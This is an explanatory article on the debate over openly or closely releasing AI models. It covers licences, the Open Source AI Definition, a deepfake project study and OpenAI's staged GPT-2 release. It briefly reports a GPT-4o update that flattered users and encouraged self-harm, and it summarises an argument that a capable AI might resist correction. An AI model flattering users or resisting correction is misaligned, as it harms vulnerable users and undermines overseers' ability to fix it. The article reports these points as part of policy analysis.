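# Open or closed release of AI models: the dispute in the open-source community

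## What is released, and what the two sides claim

A developer that has trained an AI model can keep it for its own staff, sell access over the internet, or post the files for anyone to copy. Programmers have argued about a similar choice for ordinary software since the 1980s, and many of the people who now share AI models learned their habits in that field. Some of them hold that developers should always publish models as openly as they can. Others, often just as attached to openness, think some models could do enough harm that developers should hold them back, delay them or limit who gets them. Of the 96 models that the software-industry analyst firm RedMonk was following in 2026, 51% were open in some fashion, according to its *How to Think About Open Weight Models*.

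### The parts of a model

The *weights* of a model are the numbers it learns in training, billions of them in a large language model. They are the costly part of a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by over 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. To run a model, a user also needs the architecture, which is the plan for the calculations that use the weights, and a program that performs them. The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, counts these three together as the model.

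Anyone who has a model's weights can run it on their own machines, without sending private data to another company. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of data to change its behaviour. People do this to adapt models to minority languages, legal drafting or medical notes. A model's size can make running it locally impractical. Kimi K3, a 2026 Chinese model, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and RedMonk thinks it very unlikely that anyone will run it locally. With a model that large, most users mainly gain a choice of companies to rent it from.

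An outsider can learn little from a model's weights about how they were produced. To find out why a model gives a certain answer, or to rebuild it from scratch, an outsider needs the training data and the training code, meaning the programs that prepared the data and ran the training. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) gives the example of Olmo, a language model from the research institute Ai2. Researchers added new information to Olmo's training data and observed how the model memorised or forgot it. They could do this only because Ai2 had published the full dataset and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals during training. But even with full access to the code, few organisations have the resources to train a highly capable model, as Paris, Moon and Guo point out in *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI* (2025).

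The remaining technical part is documentation, which consists of the paper describing how the developer trained the model, the test results, and the account of how it chose its data. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) sorts everything a developer might publish into three categories: access to the model itself, material for analysing its risks, and material for replicating it. The categories overlap, since an auditor looking for bias and a rival building a copy both want the training data. Developers withhold such material for reasons including privacy, competition and fear of misuse.

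The last item is the licence, the legal terms attached to the files. A permissive licence lets people use, modify, sell and pass on the model, while a use-restricted licence lets them copy and change it but forbids listed uses. It is unclear how much force these terms have. RedMonk notes that the law has not settled whether copyright covers weights, and *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Chinese military projects used Meta's models although the licence prohibited it.

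### Degrees of openness

The idea that release is a matter of degree comes largely from Solaiman, who wrote her paper at Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. She described six levels: fully closed, staged, hosted, API (a connection through which outside software sends requests to the model), downloadable, and fully open. Staged release is really a timetable, in which the developer opens a model in steps and uses the time between them to look for harm. Without it, and with a separate row for downloads that require approval, the range looks like this:

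| Form of release | What an outsider can do | What the developer still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Read announcements and selected samples, if there are any | Everything |
| Hosted access | Type requests into an app or website | Who uses the model, and when it changes or closes |
| API access | Send requests from other software; sometimes fine-tune on the developer's servers | The same, with a record of each customer's activity |
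| Gated download | Run and change the model on any suitable machine, after approval | Who receives a copy directly |
| Open-weight release | The same, without approval | The licence terms |
| Fully open release | Also inspect the data and repeat the training | The licence terms, if they carry conditions |

People usually call the first three rows "closed". The large step is from API access to download, because other people then hold copies of the model. Gating reduces the effect of that step but doesn't remove it, since a person approved for a download can pass the files to somebody else, while the developer of a gated hosted model can withdraw access later. Solaiman still counts gated downloads as a useful barrier. She also records that a cautious plan can fail. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model, and the weights leaked 12 days later.

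A second complication is that a single scale from closed to open can't show both how much a developer publishes and how much it permits. A research community of over a thousand people built the language model BLOOM in public and released its weights, data and code, so Solaiman placed it at the fully open end. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* places it one level lower because BLOOM's licence restricts what people may do with it.

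### The quarrel over the words "open source"

Journalists and companies often call any downloadable model "open source", but most such models don't meet the Open Source AI Definition, which the Open Source Initiative released in October 2024. The definition requires that anyone be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The freedom to use comes from the free-software movement, which calls it Freedom 0. The developer must also supply the weights and other parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and "data information", meaning enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system".

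A developer can provide "data information" without releasing all the data. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* divides data into four classes. A developer must share the data it has the right to share. It must state where to get data that is public and data that third parties supply or sell. It must describe data it can't lawfully pass on, such as medical records, closely enough that a hospital, say, could assemble a dataset of identical structure from its own patients' records.

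Few developers release everything the definition requires. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the required data recipe. But when volunteers tried the definition out on existing models, Olmo, EleutherAI's Pythia and Google's T5 were among those that passed, while Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed. BLOOM would probably have passed with a different licence. Part of the public confusion comes from licensing, because a developer can release weights under a genuine open-source software licence without publishing anything about the data. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* reports that half of the ten most-used models carry such a licence, but warns that this doesn't mean they meet the definition.

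Some open-source veterans reject the definition as too lax. Their main complaints, according to the free-software news site FOSS Force (2025), are that developers are allowed to withhold training data, that the term shouldn't apply to AI at all, and that stretching it will make it meaningless. The Open Source Initiative replies that requiring all the data would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche and shut it out of fields like medicine. Paris and colleagues object instead that a yes-or-no test is a poor fit for something with so many parts. The argument continues. Two years after the definition came out, the organisation held the first of a series of meetings about its future, announced in *Open Source AI Salons* (Open Source Initiative, 2026).

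The argument over what counts as open source is mostly separate from the one about harm. The Open Source Initiative calls responsible development "a separate conversation", and a person can consistently want most developers to release their complete training data and a few to release nothing. The two arguments overlap on licensing, because an open-source system must be free to use for any purpose, so a developer whose licence forbids harmful uses cannot call its system open source.

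### What both sides accept

Developers cannot recall a model's weights once they have published them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two releases by OpenAI in 2025. In April the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI went back to the previous version. If the same fault had appeared in gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model that OpenAI published that August, the company could have issued a corrected model but could not have made anyone switch to it. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which hinders casual users but does not affect copies that people have already saved.

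The developer can't monitor use either. A company that runs a model on its own servers can check who its customers are, watch for abuse and close accounts. Hugging Face counts more than 3 million downloads of gpt-oss-120b a month, but that count doesn't show how people use the files. A firm that rents out an open-weight model can monitor its own customers, but no one can monitor all the copies. Finally, people who hold the weights can remove or switch off the safeguards (the measures that stop a model from helping with harmful requests) far more easily than users of a closed model can get around them.

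These points have support well beyond the cautious camp. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), which also sets out the benefits of open weights, states that release is irreversible. Solaiman, writing from a company whose business is sharing models, grants that downloads are hard to track and make safety controls easier to disable. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) starts from the same facts and concludes that every country has an interest in managing misuse. RedMonk draws nearly the opposite conclusion, arguing that if nobody can withdraw open-weight models after release, it isn't clear that talk of restriction is relevant.

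### The two positions

*Unconditional release* is the position that the most open option available to a developer is always the right one, whatever the model contains or can do. A hospital that has trained a model on patient records can't lawfully publish the records, so under this rule it does nothing wrong if it publishes everything else. The rule does exclude every voluntary limit, including staged release, gated downloads and licences that forbid certain uses. It gives no clear answer when each option is more open in some respect, as in a choice between releasing weights without data under a permissive licence and releasing a BLOOM-style package with everything under a restrictive one.

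*Risk-dependent release* is the position that how openly a developer releases a model should depend on the harm it could cause, and that developers should hold back, delay or restrict access to some models. People who hold this position can still disagree about nearly every actual model. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), an early and careful statement of it, predicts only that "some highly capable foundation models should not be open-sourced" in future. It recommends weighing a model's possible misuse and asking whether other arrangements could deliver the benefits of openness. The forum post *Thoughts on open source AI* rejects a permanent ban and would let a developer publish a model once the developer has disclosed the threats it makes possible and society has prepared for them.

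The claim that every model should be released would be refuted by a single model that its developer should have withheld. The claim that release should depend on risk is compatible with publishing almost everything, so no number of harmless releases would refute it.

The basic disagreement between the two sides is whether publishing a model can ever be wrong. A supporter of unconditional release can condemn what someone does with a model and still deny that the developer was wrong to publish it. Researchers are divided on this. Solaiman cites a survey in which about half of language technology specialists thought that professionals are responsible for later misuse of what they release.

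Who should decide whether to release a model is a separate question from whether releasing it is right, though people often confuse the two. At present each developer decides for itself, so one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to open, as Özcan and colleagues observe. Anthropic, which keeps its own leading models closed, wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, with the results determining whether an open model adds risk. Jeffries, in *It's Time to Fight for Open Source Again*, scorns the idea that "trusted people" should guard powerful models for everyone else. Someone could agree with him and still believe that some releases are wrong, if they think the decision should be left to the developer's conscience and no authority should have the power to forbid a release.

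The burden of proof matters most when there is little evidence about a model's risks, as is usually the case for a new model. Özcan and colleagues put the burden on the developer, who should open a model only with credible evidence that its risks are manageable. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, leaned towards openness in 2024. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the NTIA's report concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but that the government should build the capacity to monitor them and to act later. When evidence is lacking, a developer following the first approach would keep a model closed, while one following the second could publish it. Law can also shift the burden implicitly. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* objects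 that vague liability standards discourage developers from opening "capable models with uncertain properties".

The NTIA holds a presumption in favour of openness, under which a model should be published unless someone shows a serious enough harm. This is strictly a form of risk-dependent release, because enough evidence would defeat the presumption. In practice, though, a strong presumption looks much like an absolute rule, and people who hold one usually count themselves on the open side. Someone who held an absolute rule would not withhold the weights of any model, even an imaginary one, and Jeffries comes close to this position. In *Open Language Models* (2026), Lambert, who helped to build Olmo, lists four motives for wanting open models: commercial interest, scientific progress, fear of concentrated power, and freedom. Only freedom leads naturally to a rule without exceptions, because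 the other three are benefits or protections against a danger, which a large enough harm could in principle outweigh.

Public declarations rarely make clear which of these a signatory believes. In the summer of 2026, well over a hundred companies, including Microsoft, NVIDIA and OpenAI, signed an open letter in favour of open-weight models. That August, Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Open Questions On Open Weights* asked who was leading the other side and answered, "Nobody's admitted to it." Yet OpenAI keeps its strongest models closed, since a company can oppose a government ban on open weights without committing to publish every model it trains.

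## The free-software rule against restricting use, and a deepfake project that followed it

Richard Stallman founded the Free Software Foundation in 1985, after he was unable to repair a broken printer because he couldn't edit its code. His definition of free software is based on the same four freedoms that the Open Source AI Definition now requires for AI models. The first, Freedom 0, is the freedom to run a program for any purpose.

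Freedom 0 applies only to licence terms. Stallman, in *Why programs must not limit the freedom to run them* (2012), explains that a distributor may not use those terms to limit what people do with a program. The law still applies, so using a free program to commit fraud is still illegal. The rule also doesn't require anyone to publish, and a programmer who keeps a program private breaks no principle of free software. Someone who thinks developers should publish every AI model therefore needs a further argument, because Freedom 0 covers only the terms of release.

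The founders of the Open Source Initiative shared Stallman's aim in 1998 but preferred to argue for it on practical grounds. They wrote it into two clauses of their definition of open source. A licence may not discriminate "against any person or group of persons", and it may not stop anyone from using the program in a particular field, such as business or genetic research. According to the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006), the clause on persons is there to attract the widest range of contributors, and the clause on fields mainly to stop licences from shutting out commercial users. These reasons hardly concern dangerous uses, but the organisation accepts that the clauses allow them. In its list of frequently asked questions, it says a developer cannot stop "evil people" from using a program: "Giving everyone freedom means giving evil people freedom,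 too."

Bruce Perens wrote the two clauses with a particular licence in mind. In *Sorry, Ms. Ehmke, The "Hippocratic License" Can't Work* (2019), he recalls that the University of California once barred the South African police from using SPICE, its program for simulating electronic circuits. When Perens came across the ban, apartheid was long over and the police included Black officers, who still could not use the program. The police had never had any use for a circuit simulator, so the ban's main effect was that Debian, the volunteer-built operating system Perens worked on, had to file SPICE under "non-free".

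### The case against exceptions

Stallman tests the rule on torture, where an exception looks most attractive. He argues that a licence forbidding the use of a program for torture would not work, because developers have to enforce licences through the state's courts. A state that tortures people will ignore the licence, and judges have dismissed lawsuits by victims of American torture on grounds of national security. He also doubts that bans on private activities would be enforceable, because licences rest on copyright, which was never meant to govern what people do with a work once they have it.

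Stallman also objects that, even if courts enforced such bans, people would disagree about what to ban. The animal-rights group PETA proposed a licence against causing pain to animals with a spine, but he supports medical experiments on animals. Others would forbid military use, but he isn't a pacifist. An operating system contains hundreds of components by different authors. If each author added a prohibition, users would have to check every licence before every task, and he expects most would give up and buy proprietary software instead.

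Better courts or a shared list of forbidden uses would weaken both of those objections, but not Stallman's third. He compares a general-purpose program to a pen. People will write terrible things with pens, including orders to torture a dissident, but he argues that a pen-maker "must not have the power to control people's activities through their pens". Because this objection is about who should have power over whom, evidence of harm would not refute it.

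Even so, he leaves developers one way to influence use, by choosing what they build. They have "no obligation to write any features" that lend themselves to activities they dislike. Under Freedom 0, a programmer may not forbid people to make fake nude pictures with a program but may decline to write features that help them do it.

### Ethical source

A programmer who objected to the work of ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, took down his code after discovering that a company with an ICE contract was using it. The code was back within hours. Ruby Central's *A Vision For Ethics In Open Source Software* traces the Hippocratic License, which software developer Coraline Ada Ehmke released in 2019, to this incident. One early wording forbade uses that knowingly harm "underprivileged individuals or groups", and another referred to the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights.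 Boing Boing (2019) reported that Ehmke told critics the Open Source Definition was "horribly dated" because it gave developers no way to keep their technology from fascists. The Organization for Ethical Source, founded in December 2020, now promotes a wider programme in which licences are only one tool. Under this programme, developers share their code with reuse "bounded by ethical constraints" and design safeguards against misuse.

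Supporters of ethical source also care about freedom, but they start with the person who wrote the software. The essay *I don't want my software to kill people* argues that authors who give their code away should be able to rule out some uses of it. Third Bit's *Thoughts on the Hippocratic License* (2022) adds that free-software authors impose conditions of their own. The standard example is the GNU General Public License, or GPL, which requires anyone who distributes a changed version of a program to do so on the same free terms. The usual reply is that the GPL's conditions apply to distributing a program, whereas Freedom 0 protects running it. That distinction is a little blurred, since a variant of the GPL also covers people who only offer a program's functions over a network. Third Bit has a point that free-software authors already use copyright to enforce their values, but the GPL protects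 the next user's freedom, while the Hippocratic License protects people who may never use the program.

Perens replied that "harm" is too contested a word for a licence. The classical Hippocratic Oath forbade doctors to provide abortions, and a ban on harming vulnerable groups could cover a war to liberate them. He suggested that Ehmke campaign for better laws, and offered his support. In a March 2020 mailing-list debate quoted in *Ethical open source licensing* (Weimer, 2020), she answered that her licence relies on human-rights minimums agreed by the world's governments, not on anyone's private morals. That would be a fair answer to the worry about endless private bans if everyone adopted the same list, but other ethical licences target companies that overwork their programmers or extract fossil fuels.

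Enforcement is the harder problem. According to LWN's *Kuhn*, the free-software advocate Bradley Kuhn argued after Russia's invasion of Ukraine that courts able to punish war crimes would hardly need a copyright claim as well. A 2025 post on the blog liw.fi adds that powerful wrongdoers ignore licences while conscientious users have to work around them. An open-source fundraising project for nonprofits narrowly avoided such trouble in 2020, when the creator of a testing tool it had once used moved the tool to the Hippocratic License, whose restrictions conflict with the GPL family. Ehmke argues that the companies most likely to offend do read licences. In Stack Overflow's *Can you stop your open-source project from being used for evil?* (2022), she says that large companies and their lawyers "care very much about what a license says".

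Both sides can be right about enforcement, because they have different offenders in mind. A ban can deter a company with a legal department, such as the one in the ICE affair, but will do little to stop an anonymous person at home. Developers of AI models later wrote such bans into licences like BLOOM's. The bans are hard to enforce for deepfake software, because many of the people who misuse it are anonymous.

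### Eleven interviews in a deepfake project

A deepfake is a video that puts one person's face on another person's body. For *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source* (2022), Widder, Nafus and colleagues interviewed eleven members of a volunteer project that makes deepfake software. They chose the project as an extreme case. A 2019 study had found that 96% of deepfakes online were non-consensual pornography, nearly all of it depicting famous women.

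The project grew out of a face-swapping algorithm that an anonymous user had posted on Reddit. Its first leader copied the algorithm to GitHub, a site for sharing code, and later leaders rewrote it and released it under the GPL. In a public statement, they praised artistic, political and educational uses and refused support for non-consensual or otherwise unethical ones. More than 500 users were often online at once, asking for help and showing off their videos.

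The interviewees had written code, helped users, moderated discussions or made deepfakes, some of them professionally. All were men, mostly from the United States and Europe, with a median of seven years' programming experience. Most of the interviews were calls of about an hour, and two were in text chat. The interviewer, who had no fixed script, asked one moderator whether anybody had considered giving up the project's open-source status. He asked one leader how he would feel if someone used the tool for something he disagreed with, and the leader said he wouldn't feel "particularly bad", though it would bother him if such a video went viral with the project's name attached.

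The study covers only eleven volunteers from one project, so it can't establish how common their views are among programmers, but it does show how people reason when they hold to Freedom 0 and dislike much of what it permits. The volunteers' arguments vary in strength, and Ehmke asks whether they are "comforting fictions" in a talk about the study, *Four Reasons Not to Care About Ethics in Open Source*.

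### The members' arguments

Several members said the licence left them unable to restrict how the software was used. "There are no restrictions on it. And we can't do anything about that," said one leader, who had helped choose the licence. By then the licence was hard to change because many anonymous past contributors would have had to consent. A moderator thought that closing the code would "kill the project".

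As a statement about the terms of use, this is correct. It doesn't cover the choice of features, which Stallman leaves to the developer. Members had discussed a filter to block pornographic material and a watermark to identify fakes. The GPL permits both, but it also lets anyone remove them, so many members saw "no point". One leader feared that a filter would make matters worse, because somebody would publish a fork (a separate copy of the project) without it and users would leave for a community with no moderators or ethical rules.

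Another member disagreed, saying that the people making pornography weren't much interested in how the software worked and "just want the end result". He thought built-in restrictions would stop many of them, though they wouldn't stop very good programmers. David Gray Widder, the study's lead author, took the same view in *Episode 4* of an Open Source Initiative podcast. He called such a restriction a "speed bump" and said that preventing even 10% of harmful uses would matter to the women concerned. Neither side had any figures. How well such a restriction works depends largely on how easily an unskilled person can find an altered copy, since one good programmer can remove a filter for everybody else.

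Members argued from inevitability just as often, saying that if the project closed tomorrow, people would turn to its competitors. One leader said this even about a probable attempt to sway an election with the project's software. Others thought a ban would only drive the work underground, and one compared progress to an unstoppable steam engine. EleutherAI, a volunteer group, made a version of the inevitability argument about language models.

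The members' argument that someone would build the technology anyway is partly hard to deny. The original algorithm was already widely available, and no single volunteer could withdraw it. But members went on to claim that it made no difference whether they built it, which does not follow. Some conceded that stopping would cause a delay, and a delay spares some people. Widder pointed out in the podcast that open-source projects are always short of labour, so volunteers who go elsewhere do slow the work down. The members' pride in their work also weakens their argument. One leader said he worked on the project to make an "impenetrable area of computer science" accessible to ordinary people. If he was succeeding, his work affected who could produce deepfakes, including people with bad intentions.

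Other members said the software was just a tool. Nobody blames a paint manufacturer for an offensive painting, or Photoshop for a faked photograph. That is a good reason to blame the person who makes the video, but it doesn't show that the toolmaker has no responsibility. Widder and colleagues draw on the philosopher Bruno Latour, who argued that an object's design invites some uses and hinders others. In the podcast, Widder gave the example of a gun, which you can throw like a Frisbee, though it doesn't work well as one.

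Some members called the tool neutral, but colleagues contradicted them by relying on its design for safety. Some of these colleagues felt there was little to worry about because convincing deepfakes took a lot of skill and expensive hardware. One suspected that the leaders kept the software difficult on purpose to deter people with bad intentions. If difficulty protects people, then the tool's design affects how much harm it does, and the leaders were working to make the results more realistic.

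The boldest argument was that more deepfakes would be good for the public. One leader called this "inoculation", saying that satirical fakes teach people "not to just blindly believe what they see". Another member supposed that if only a few wealthy experts had Photoshop, people would trust doctored photographs far more readily. Exposure to fakes could plausibly make people harder to deceive, but Widder and colleagues collected no data that could test this. It also would not help the victims of most deepfakes. A woman whose face appears in a pornographic video can suffer anxiety or lose her job even if every viewer knows that the video is fake. General distrust may also lead people to doubt genuine recordings, and one member said it would be "scary" if nobody could trust video evidence any more.

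### Refusing to help

The project's moderators banned anyone who mentioned pornographic material, and its leaders refused to give technical advice to people who wanted to make it. "Best we can do is say, we refuse to support you," said one. This is compatible with Freedom 0, since a licence gives users the right to run a program but doesn't oblige volunteers to help them. Members disagreed about what was morally acceptable. At least one thought it was acceptable to make pornography of a person without their consent so long as nobody else saw it.

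Widder and colleagues say that these efforts had clear effects, but their main evidence is that users approved of them. Nobody measured misuse, and people who misused the software could keep quiet about it. One leader sometimes learned of pornographic uses from crash reports. He tried not to read those details, because the reports helped him fix bugs.

The project's leaders acted partly out of conscience and partly under outside pressure. Google had removed the project from its search results, and GitHub had put its page behind a login. To get the login requirement lifted, one leader adopted a code of conduct and helped GitHub remove pornographic images from old discussions. The companies that host open-source projects evidently don't treat Freedom 0 as absolute, and their pressure changed the project's behaviour in ways the licence could not. But they applied it unevenly. Leaders complained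 that a rival project linked directly to a pornographic site for technical support and had apparently faced no such penalty.

### Faulty code and harmful use

Widder and colleagues use the case to distinguish two kinds of harm at opposite ends of a continuum. *Implementation harms* come from errors in the code, the algorithm or the data, and programmers can fix them without changing what the software is for. If a program that predicts reoffending is biased against some defendants, outsiders who can inspect it have a better chance of finding out why. One interviewee described a closed-source deepfake app that had secretly used its customers' computers to mine cryptocurrency, which would be harder to hide in public code.

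*Use harms* occur when software works as intended but someone uses it for a bad purpose. Better code doesn't prevent these harms and may worsen them by producing more convincing fakes. Anyone can inspect open code, but not what other people do with their copies, so nobody can trace the harm back or correct it. After staff protests, Google declined to renew a contract to supply the US military with AI that could improve drone targeting, but a volunteer project has no such contract to end.

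The distinction explains why people in the dispute over AI models so often argue about different things. Supporters of openness point to flaws that outsiders found by looking inside, and their opponents point to people who used a working model to hurt somebody. Both can be describing the same release. The balance is less favourable for open-weight models than for ordinary software, because weights published without training data allow every use but only part of the inspection.

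### Deepfake models after Stable Diffusion

Widder's interviewees could not say how often people misused their software. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) came close to measuring this for image generators by counting downloads of fine-tuned variants of open models. Most of the variants they studied were small add-ons that adapt a general image generator to depict one particular person. On Civitai, a site for sharing image models, they found 34,439 variants that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity". People downloaded these 14,908,183 times between November 2022, when the site opened, and the end of 2024. Some of the subjects were barely public figures, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

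The researchers also examined by hand just over 2,000 deepfake variants of two popular model families, Stable Diffusion and Flux. About 96% depicted women, and none of the descriptions mentioned consent. It is less certain how many variants were for sexual images. Uploaders had tagged 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models "sexy" but very few "nude", perhaps to stay within the site's rules. For ethical reasons, Hawkins and colleagues generated no pictures themselves, and a download doesn't show what a person made with it. But one download can produce any number of images, and the count leaves out anything people shared privately.

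These figures raise some doubts about the arguments from the interviews. The comparison with paint may suit a general image generator, but it fits poorly with an add-on whose only function is to depict one named actress. The inoculation argument seems irrelevant, since people who download such an add-on already know that the pictures will be fake. The evidence on inevitability is mixed. Uploads jumped in August 2024, when the company Black Forest Labs released Flux, and reached almost 2,400 that December. The timing suggests that a single release can speed up uploads considerably. But a second company was also supplying what the makers of Stable Diffusion had supplied before, as the inevitability argument would predict.

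The count also offers some support for the "speed bump". Civitai strictly prohibited photorealistic depictions of minors, reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models for child abuse imagery, and hosted no photorealistic models of minors that the researchers could find. Its looser rules on adults banned suggestive pictures of real people but did not clearly ban models that could produce them, and such models were plentiful. Hugging Face, whose rules required consent, hosted fewer than 200 of the roughly 2,000 variants. The two sites attract different users, so the rules may not explain the whole gap, and offenders can trade files elsewhere. Still, hosts that enforced a clear rule seem to have made a good deal of material harder to get.

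### A disagreement among supporters of openness

Members of the deepfake project never seriously considered an alternative to an open-source licence. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports much less agreement at a workshop for people who work on open technology and its social effects. Widder co-wrote the paper, as did staff of the Open Source Initiative and Mozilla. Seventy-five people registered for the workshop, more than half of them academics. In groups of seven to nine, they imagined a desirable world ten years ahead and then listed steps that might lead there. The organisers chose not to seek consensus, and afterwards searched the notes for proposals that would be hard to carry out together.

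The groups agreed more easily about the distant future than about what to do next. One group's list included both "Openness is not voluntary; it is compulsory" and "Closed when necessary to protect socially marginalized communities." Elsewhere, one proposal would have given developers of open models a legal safe harbour, while another would have made developers liable for foreseeable harms. Some participants wanted open models to be ethically better than closed ones. Others objected to holding open models to any higher standard because it might discourage people from contributing. Participants also suggested making openness the norm for systems that governments buy, with narrow exceptions where it could endanger vulnerable groups.

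Smith and colleagues trace these conflicts to a difference in values. Some participants treated openness as good in itself, and others as a means to fairness or public benefit. The second group can accept exceptions when openness works against those goals, as when someone turns a woman's face into a downloadable file. It isn't clear from the workshop how common either view is, because nobody took a vote, most participants were based in the United States, and the organisers chose them by invitation and nomination.

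## Withholding GPT-2, and the volunteers who built open models in reply (2015–2022)

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit that promised to give its work away. Its co-chairs, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, told the journalist Steven Levy why. Musk preferred many AIs to a few. Altman expected AI to surpass human intelligence and wanted everyone to have it, "instead of useable by, say, just Google". Levy asked whether this would also help a Dr. Evil. Altman answered that most people are good and together keep the bad ones in check. He thought many AIs would likewise keep bad ones in check, but that nothing could restrain a single AI vastly stronger than the rest. This argument about concentrated power has outlasted OpenAI's own openness, and the companies behind the 2026 letter on open-weight models made a version of it.

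### Alexander's objection

Scott Alexander quoted the interview that same month in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), a post on his blog Slate Star Codex. He argued that sharing would protect people only if AI improved slowly and did what its owners wanted, and he doubted both.

His first premise was that AI might improve very suddenly. Evolution took about twenty million years to get from horned cows to hominids with spears, but only tens of thousands more to get to nuclear weapons. Similarly, a research group with an AI as clever as a cow might need to do little more than enlarge it to make it much smarter. If AI went from cow to superhuman within weeks, there would be no period in which many roughly equal AIs could restrain each other.

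His second premise was that safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI. Computers do what programmers tell them, which is often not what they meant. Google can fix its maps when they direct a driver over a cliff, but an AI more capable than its makers might resist correction. A careful developer, whom Alexander called Dr. Good, would therefore spend years on tests that a careless Dr. Amoral would skip. If Dr. Good published his findings before finishing his tests, Dr. Amoral could download them and switch the system on. Alexander concluded that open publication lets the most careless person in the world determine how soon such an AI is switched on.

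He also thought the founders exaggerated the danger of monopoly. Governments break up companies that grow too strong, and competitors had overtaken Microsoft without anyone giving away its secrets. A company could overpower a government only if its AI improved too fast for anyone to react. If such an AI also stayed obedient, Dr. Evil would be a real threat, which would be a reason to keep the research from him.

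OpenAI's founders discussed Alexander's post within weeks, according to emails from the *Musk v. Altman* court case reprinted in Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026). On 2 January 2016 Demis Hassabis, who ran Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, warned Musk that open-sourcing AI was no "panacea" for safety and might increase the risk to the world. He linked to the post and asked for counter-arguments.

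Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founding scientists, restated the two premises to his colleagues and concluded that publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous, with an "overwhelming amount of hardware", to build an unsafe AI. He argued that OpenAI should therefore become less open as it came closer to its goal. He wrote that the "Open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He thought sharing was still the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes", and Musk agreed with him.

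OpenAI (2024) published part of this exchange after Musk sued, as proof that he had never understood the mission to require open-sourcing the most advanced AI. His one-word reply is weak evidence of what he had agreed to, since Sutskever named no date or threshold. But the exchange shows that less than a month after promising to share everything, the founders privately accepted that what they released could depend on the risk.

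### What the objection needs

Sutskever's mention of hardware points to a weakness in Alexander's argument. Dr. Amoral is dangerous only if the published findings are most of what he needs. In August 2026 Alexander conceded on his later blog, Astral Codex Ten, that he had objected before people understood how important computing power was, and had assumed that AI would consist of algorithms that "could simply leak". In that case, anyone with an open model could have become a leading laboratory. As things are, he wrote, they can use such a model but not improve on it. This is slightly overstated, since people often fine-tune open-weight models, but few of them could train the next generation. He now calls himself neutral on open weights.

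The objection also assumes that the jump is sudden and that the careful developer is ahead. If AI improves gradually, people can see a careless developer's failures while the systems are still weak enough to correct, and Alexander granted that OpenAI's plan made the most sense in that case. If Dr. Amoral gets there first, Dr. Good's secrecy protects nobody, and Alexander feared that several careless teams were already racing.

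The importance of hardware also weakens the founders' argument. If an AI's strength depends on the machines that run it, a company with far more computers would keep much of its advantage even if everybody had the same files.

OpenAI first withheld a finished model because it worried about what people would do with it. Alexander's argument gave no reason to withhold that model, which was too weak to take over anything.

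### Why OpenAI held GPT-2 back

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. When given an invented news item about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, GPT-2 continued the story for several passable paragraphs and made up a biologist from La Paz. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) said the company would publish only a much smaller version because of possible malicious uses, and called this an "experiment in responsible disclosure".

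*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) lists fake news, emails impersonating real people and automated abuse on social media among the feared harms. Solaiman led the report at OpenAI before she moved to Hugging Face and drew up her six levels of release.

Fear of misuse was only part of OpenAI's motive for withholding GPT-2. Shevlane's doctoral thesis, *Artefacts of Intelligence*, draws on interviews with OpenAI staff, who are given invented names. Cameron, a senior member, remembered generating fake stories in an airport about Brexit and about Miley Cyrus shoplifting, and being alarmed at how good they were. People had told him not to release the model before the American elections of November 2018. But he also described the decision as "a symbolic thing". He expected AI to advance quickly, and thought that researchers who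 didn't start changing their publishing habits while it seemed "like a big joke" wouldn't be ready when it mattered. OpenAI also wanted to speak before Google, whose researchers had just listed realistic long articles among the exciting applications of a similar model. Cameron assumed Google would release its work in the usual way.

### Four releases in nine months

OpenAI had trained GPT-2 in four sizes, measured by number of parameters (roughly, the count of a model's weights), and published them from smallest to largest. At first it promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. In May it began calling the plan a staged release.

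| 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI published alongside |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A research paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Samples of text from all four sizes, to help others build detectors |
| August | 774 million | A first report on social effects and a model contract for sharing unreleased models |
| November | 1.5 billion | An updated report and a detector |

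Between releases, four outside institutions studied the models under agreements with OpenAI. The University of Oregon looked for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin examined how easily software could recognise text from fine-tuned versions of GPT-2.

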